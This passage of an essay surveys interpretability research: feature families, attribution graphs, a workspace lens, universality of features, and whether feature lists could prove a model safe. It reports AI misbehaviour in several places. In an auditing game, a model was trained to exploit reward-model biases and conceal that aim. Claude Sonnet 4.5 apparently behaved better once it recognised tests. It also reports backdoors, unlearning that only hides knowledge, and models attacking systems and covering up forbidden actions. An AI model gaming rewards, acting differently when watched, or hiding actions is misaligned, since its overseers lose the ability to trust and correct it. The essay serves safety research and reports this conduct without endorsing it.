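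Li and colleagues measured the effect on about 16,000 SAE features from the middle of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They grouped features that tended to be active in the same 256-token blocks, without using the features' directions, and then tested whether features in the same group also had similar directions. They did, by 74 or 954 standard deviations more than random directions would, depending on the test. When the features were divided into two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text. The structure is real, but a division into code and English is very coarse. Some of the closeness may also come from feature splitting, in which an SAE splits one feature into several with similar directions.

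Their search for finer structure went less well. They looked for parallelograms, such as the well-known one in which the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen", and at first found mostly noise, because irrelevant properties such as word length distorted the shapes. Removing these properties made the parallelograms much clearer. However, they did this with the model's activations for word pairs whose relations they already knew, so the result does not show that anyone could discover such relations from a list of features.

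### A family that forms a curve

The best example of a feature family in a language model comes from line breaking. Much text has a fixed line width, so a model has to predict where each line ends. Its input is tokens rather than characters, so it has to count the characters itself. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

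They found ten features that activate at different distances along the line of text. For example, one covers roughly characters 35 to 55 and another 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time. The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions, and the ten features mark positions along it. A single straight direction would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, while a separate dimension for each count would use far too many dimensions.

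The model uses these curves to determine where to break a line. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current position so that it aligns with the curve for the line width when the line is nearly full. The model then represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. When the researchers replaced the activations for one count with those for another, the model changed where it broke the line.

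This is close to what Olah hoped for, including the resemblance to curve detectors. It also supports his warning about starting from a theory. A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly, which could have convinced someone that the model stores it along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and similar tests but made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They then used the features to work out where to look.

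But people had to find the curve in the SAE-like dictionary themselves. They noticed that ten of its 10 million features belonged together, and they could describe the curve because they knew what a character count is. Gurnee and colleagues write that this is much harder for concepts nobody knows how to measure. They call the extra work of reassembling many small features a "complexity tax".

### Attribution graphs

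Feature families group similar features, but to follow a computation, researchers also need to know how different features work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show the steps behind a model's next token on one prompt.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from there on. Substituting it for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token 50 per cent of the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. The researchers therefore add a correction for every error on the prompt they are studying and hold the attention patterns fixed. The result matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the direct effect of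 one feature on another becomes a simple product:

*effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t*

A full graph can have millions of these connections. An automatic step removes about nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections remain. Researchers then label the features by hand and merge those that play the same part on that prompt. For example, when the model completes an acronym for "Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merge them because only the initial D matters. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

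Interventions show that the graphs capture some of the model's actual computation. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit on one path and the approximate size of the sum on another. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which altered the last digit but not the tens digit. But the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they cannot show why the model moved information from one word to another, which is sometimes the main question.

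Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method more widely in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs shared features for smallness, opposites and largeness, along with separate features for the language of the answer. Olah's one example of a family in language models was neurons for a particular token in a particular language. With a separate feature for every combination, 1,000 concepts in three languages would take 3,000 features, while shared concept features plus one feature for each language would take about 1,003. Haiku uses both approaches, and it shares more across languages than a smaller model does.

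Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of the order in the published diagrams comes from people grouping features by hand, one prompt at a time. Olah had hoped that a model's features would already be organised in a way that held across prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for such general organisation in the weights between features, where Olah had expected it to appear. They did not find it in the weights alone, because many of the strongest connections joined unrelated features that are never active together, a side effect of storing so much in the residual stream. More of the connections made sense once the researchers accounted for how often features were active together, which revealed part of the organisation.

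### A workspace, found from the top down

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the nearest thing to an organ so far. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, and that people can report and reason about this part. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude models.

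Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer they calculate how a small change in the activations *h* affects the final layer, and average this over positions in 1,000 prompts:

*J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h*

Multiplying an activation by *J* and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its output gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging picks out what the model can generally express in words, rather than what it outputs in one context.

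The words with high scores often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, but they affect what the model does. When the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to match. The method often fails, though. Of 192 swaps of various kinds, 76 produced the expected answer, rising to 101 at double strength. With a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer about which language the passage was in, but the model kept writing fluent Spanish.

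Character counting shows the same contrast. When the model is only breaking lines, no numbers appear in the lens and swapping numbers has no effect, so the model can evidently count without putting the count into the workspace. When someone asks how long the line is, numbers appear and swapping them changes the answer.

The workspace runs from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end. It holds around 25 word directions at a time and accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations. Removing its strongest contents across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to almost zero but left most ordinary next-token predictions unchanged.

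This is larger-scale structure in Olah's sense, but the researchers started with a theory about brains and searched for representations that the model could put into words, rather than building up from features and circuits. Olah had warned against this kind of search. The researchers' swaps address part of his concern, because a direction that merely correlates with a concept would not normally change so many answers in the right way. They also blended the inputs for two countries and found, without using the lens, that the activations began to settle on one or the other at about the layer where the workspace starts. As a further check, they looked at SAE features and found that MLP layers most strongly amplified the ones closest to the workspace.

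Neel Nanda reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, in one of the commentaries Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy positions corrupt its averages. Their corrected version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better.

### Do different models learn the same features?

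This work would be more useful if it carried over to other models. In 2020 Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could fill in once and use for every network. If universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope those stopped changing every year.

Image models gave some reason for optimism. Voss and colleagues found that the split between colour and black-and-white reappeared when they retrained the same network, used other architectures or switched to another set of photographs.

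In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through each and looked for neurons that consistently activated on the same inputs across the models. Only 1 to 5 per cent did, and most of these had clear meanings and fell into a few families. The low figure is unsurprising if models store features as mixtures of neurons, since two models could learn the same features and mix them differently. It fits less well with Cammarata's view that neurons are the right units, because most of the units would then have changed from one training run to the next. However, GPT-2 is small and old, so the result may not hold for current models.

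Michael Lan and colleagues compared SAE features from different language models, also in 2024. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations were most similar, then compared how the two sets of feature directions were arranged. The arrangements were much more alike than with random pairings, especially in the middle layers. This is good evidence that the models organise what they share in similar ways, but similarity scores for paired features don't measure how many features the models have in common.

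SAEs might also learn different features each time they are trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations with different random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other SAE had a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7), both in the weights that read the activations and in those that rebuild them. Two SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their roughly 32,000 features. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features appeared in no other run, and many of these were easy to interpret.

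The model was the same each time, so these differences are not evidence against universality. They show that an SAE does not reliably list a model's features, and that a low overlap between the SAEs of two different models would be hard to interpret. SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of activations agreed more often, and earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent overlap. Some features are also much more stable than others. Gurnee and colleagues found the family of character-count features in dictionaries of several sizes, although some of those features split.

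These results make it likely that models share many features, particularly common ones. A periodic table of features would also need a method that gives the same list each time, and SAEs do not yet do that.

### From circuits to scaling laws

Olah's most ambitious idea was that circuits might explain why larger models do better. He started from the induction head and the bump it leaves in a model's error curve. If "Dursley" followed "Vernon" earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Dursley" the next time "Vernon" appears. This normally takes two attention layers. A head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, so "Dursley" is marked "Vernon". A head in the second layer then attends to a token whose mark matches the current token.

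In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues tested the link between these heads and the bump. Models with one attention layer had no bump, but it appeared when the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form these heads. The evidence for the link was strong in small models but mostly correlational in large ones. Olah also thinks induction heads explain a lump in the original scaling-law curves at the transition from one-layer to two-layer models.

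The essay speculates more broadly that each circuit creates its own valley in the loss landscape, and that larger models have room for more circuits. To explain scaling this way, researchers would need to know how much room each circuit takes, how much it reduces the loss, and which other circuits it depends on.

Eric Michaud and colleagues worked out a simple version of this in 2023. Suppose that a model learns separate skills, starting with the most common, and that the *k*-th skill matters on a share of tokens proportional to *k*^−(1+α). Suppose also that each skill lowers the error by the same amount wherever it matters. After *n* skills, the remaining error is proportional to the sum of all the later terms, which is roughly

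*n*^−α / α

If the number of skills grows in proportion to the model's size, the error follows a power law in size, as real scaling curves do. With α = 0.08, which is about right for language models, a model ten times as large has about 17 per cent less of this error. The total error can fall smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly, because many skills appear at different times.

Many theories can produce a power law, so the fit alone is weak evidence. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted behaviour on artificial tasks built from separate skills. For real language models, they grouped tokens by how the model's weights would need to change to predict them better, and tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed the expected pattern. These groups are not circuits, and the simple theory leaves out the dependencies Olah considered important.

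One of the groups, in the smallest model they studied, involved predicting newlines in fixed-width text. Gurnee and colleagues later worked out the mechanism behind this skill in Haiku. It needs a count of characters, an estimate of the line width, a guess at the next word and many attention heads working together. A model probably uses some of these parts for other tasks too, which would make it hard to treat skills as separate items that each require their own share of a model's size, as the simple theory does.

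## Could a complete list of features show that a model is safe?

Olah describes one ambition as the "north star" of the group's research: being able to claim that a model will never lie, or never manipulate people. The difficulty is the word "never". Let *harm(x)* be 1 if a model deliberately does something harmful on input *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary test estimates

*the average of harm(x) over inputs drawn from some collection*

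while Olah wants to show that

*harm(x) = 0 for every possible x*

More testing does not close this gap. If a model passes a million randomly chosen tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. That still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion conversations, and it holds only if the conversations resemble the tests, whereas Olah is worried about inputs that don't. The essay limits the claim to "deliberate" failures, which makes it a little easier to establish, but Olah admits that how to define them is very unclear.

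### From inputs to features

No one can go through every input, but the model has to process them all with the same features, so someone with a complete list of features could check those instead. In their 2022 paper on toy models, Elhage and colleagues had described such a list as a way to make statements about all of a network's computation, which would cover problems nobody had thought to look for.

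They did not propose searching the list for deception and declaring the model safe if it was missing. A model that can follow a detective novel has to represent deception. They suggested a subtler kind of claim, which might look like this:

*for every feature f: if f represents deception, f plays no part in circuit C*

Here *C* might be the circuit that determines what the model tells its user. The argument is valid, but it applies only if the list is complete, the labels are correct on every input, and the harm shows up in features someone can check.

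Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have not produced a complete list of features. They leave part of the activations unexplained, and two SAEs trained on the same model can learn mostly different features. A missing feature might be the one that matters, and the list would not show that it was missing. Some behaviour may also have no feature of its own. A chess program could always move its knights legally without representing the rule anywhere, because many small circuits together produce legal moves. A tendency to mislead people could be spread across many circuits in the same way.

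Even the features researchers have found are hard to label reliably. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at text that activates it, but the safety claim has to cover text unlike anything they looked at. Some features may not describe the text at all. For example, a feature might count how many times the model has repeated an internal step, and nobody could recognise that from a list of passages. A mathematician, replying to an essay by Leo Gao discussed below, asked whether each explanation might hold for only one region of the data, with none covering all of it. Researchers would then have to show that their explanations covered every region, which is much the same problem as covering every input.

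Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disputed the assumption about harm in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published three months after Olah's essay. He argued that no feature is dangerous or safe in itself, just as the danger of a substance is hard to predict from its atoms. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns. Models can also do some of their thinking outside the network, for instance in notes they write and later read, so a harmful plan might consist of steps that each look harmless.

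"Toy Models of Superposition" already partly answered the gun example, because its proposal covers what a feature is connected to as well as what it represents. But this means checking circuits, which far outnumber features. Another common reply is that interpretability can help without being complete. By the time of a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models fully. He thought that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, together with other safety methods, should still help people muddle through. This is a good defence of interpretability, but it gives up on showing that a model will never do certain things.

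### The problem of combinations

Suppose the list were complete and every label correct. Two harmless features might still be harmful together. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, and the number of pairs is

*34,000,000 × 33,999,999 / 2 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁴*

A program that checked a million pairs of features a second would take about 18 years to check them all. Checking every group of three at the same rate would take about 200 million years.

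Researchers would need to check pairs of features as well as single ones, because the effects of features in a neural network don't simply add up. Imagine a neuron that computes *ReLU(a + b − 1.5)*, where *a* is 1 when a feature representing "this task is real, not a test" is active, and *b* is 1 when a feature representing "nobody is watching" is active. The neuron outputs 0 if only one of the features is active and 0.5 if both are. A researcher who switched on one feature at a time would conclude that neither affected this neuron.

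These numbers overstate the problem. This neuron's output is itself a feature, roughly "real and unobserved", so a complete list would include it. When a model computes a combination in this way, researchers can check the result without checking every pair. They would still miss combinations that affect the answer directly, or that form only over many steps of a long task.

Few features are active at once, which also helps. If 300 are active on a token, they form about 45,000 pairs, which a computer could check while the model runs. But this monitoring would cover only the inputs people actually give the model, so it could stop a lie without showing that the model would never lie.

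### Do features beat simpler methods?

Even an incomplete list might be useful if it worked better than the alternatives. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this. They compared a linear probe on a model's activations with a probe on a few SAE features, using each to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They expected the SAE probe to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of request, because it would rely on meaningful concepts instead of accidental patterns in the training examples.

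The ordinary probe was close to perfect, even on unfamiliar data. A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not separate the training examples well. About 20 features could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had lost information that mattered for this task. The researchers then made SAE research a lower priority.

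Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year after comparing SAE probes with simpler methods on 113 datasets. They included conditions that might have favoured SAEs, such as very few examples or incorrect labels, but found that SAE probes had no consistent advantage.

These results count against SAEs as detectors of something people can already name. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find a problem nobody has thought of, which was the main attraction of listing features. (A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies its target, as in Olah's dog-head example, although this one held up well on new data.)

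In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used an auditing game to test the search for unknown problems in a model. They trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

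Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to it, failed. SAE features helped by pointing to the idea of reward-model bias, but the teams also searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour. With so few teams, nobody can say how much the features contributed. The game is evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps an auditor find a planted objective, but it can't show that a model is safe when an auditor finds nothing.

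In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried the same kind of work with single neurons, which need no dictionary. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did about as well as trained methods at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

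Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the retrained models had backdoors, which are behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off, and examining the neurons that had changed helped an auditor find them. This is a more modest task than listing everything a model represents, because the auditor can use the original model to narrow the search.

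Shone and Dunlap tested methods of "unlearning", which developers use to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The knowledge in these tests was about cyberattacks, and most of the methods appeared to hide it instead of removing it. Relying on behaviour alone is therefore risky, because a model can fail every question on a test and still contain the answers.

### Letting AI do the reading

If a list has millions of entries, AI systems may have to read it. Olah was quite sympathetic to this idea because he thought AI was improving exponentially and interpretability might keep up only by using the same progress. He considered OpenAI's then-recent attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4 an interesting proof of concept.

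Olah still hoped that people could do the work themselves, and compared having AI do it to the proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. The computer checked far more cases than a person could follow, and many people found the proof unsatisfying. Olah admitted to a similar reaction but also had a practical worry. If one AI system audits another, people need a reason to trust the auditor, and ways around this problem could make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

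The practical worry seems stronger than the comparison with computer proofs. A small, separate program can check each step of such a proof, so mathematicians don't have to trust the program that found it. An AI system's account of what another model is "thinking" has no steps that can be checked this way.

Anthropic researchers ran into this problem with a tool that turns activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The other reads only *z* and tries to rebuild *h*. Training reduces

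*‖h − AR(z)‖²*

where *AR(z)* is the second copy's reconstruction. It resembles an SAE that uses a few paragraphs of English in place of a dictionary. The trained versions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle end up using a code that people can't read. To discourage this, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalise the copy that writes the descriptions for drifting too far from that style. The resulting descriptions are readable but include false details. For a text about a dynasty, for example, the description might name a king the text never mentions.

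The tool was still useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated only the questions into English. In another test, the model was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned the edited text back into activations and used the difference to steer the model. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time.

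Olah's worry about trust applies to this tool because both halves begin as copies of the model being studied. If that model had learned to conceal something, the copy that writes the descriptions might conceal it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no evidence that this happens, and they back up their main findings with other methods. But they have only indirect checks for one important use. The descriptions sometimes suggest that Claude believes it is being tested when it has not said so. The researchers cannot observe this belief directly, but they found such descriptions more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

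A description of a single neuron is easier to check, because it predicts what will activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues asked a model to write text matching their AI-written descriptions of neurons. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which confirms that the descriptions captured what the neurons respond to most. A neuron could still have a rare second role that its description leaves out.

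### Three strategies

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they had found it easy to fool themselves. For much of 2024 they had made SAE reconstructions more accurate without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. They now choose "proxy tasks", concrete problems on which success would show progress towards safety, and try the simplest method first.

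Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, its rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0 per cent, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The team did not need a complete list of features for this, or even an SAE. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

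Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and that researchers who insist on a clear route to impact will miss such discoveries. Olah had defended curiosity on similar grounds. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out that the ambitious approach will work with more time.

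Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends that approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which can take many experiments and still mislead, whereas a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from today's, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

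Gao trains models in which most weights are zero, so each part has few connections. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 picks the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Gao trains these models from scratch to be easy to understand, while GPT-2 was an ordinary model. Gao expects researchers could extend the technique to existing models, but the nearer goal is an understandable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

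Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has devised. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has room to measure progress, but a commenter doubted that the goal is reachable at all. The commenter argued that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires accounting for the whole model, to show that no hidden structure elsewhere undermines the answer. The same objection applies equally to Olah's list. Another commenter made what may be the best case for continuing. If developers train a model against a simple warning signal, they encourage it to hide whatever triggers the signal, whereas a full explanation might let them fix the cause.

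Anthropic's interpretability team has moved closer to DeepMind's position. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading it. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

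Lindsey also reports that giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
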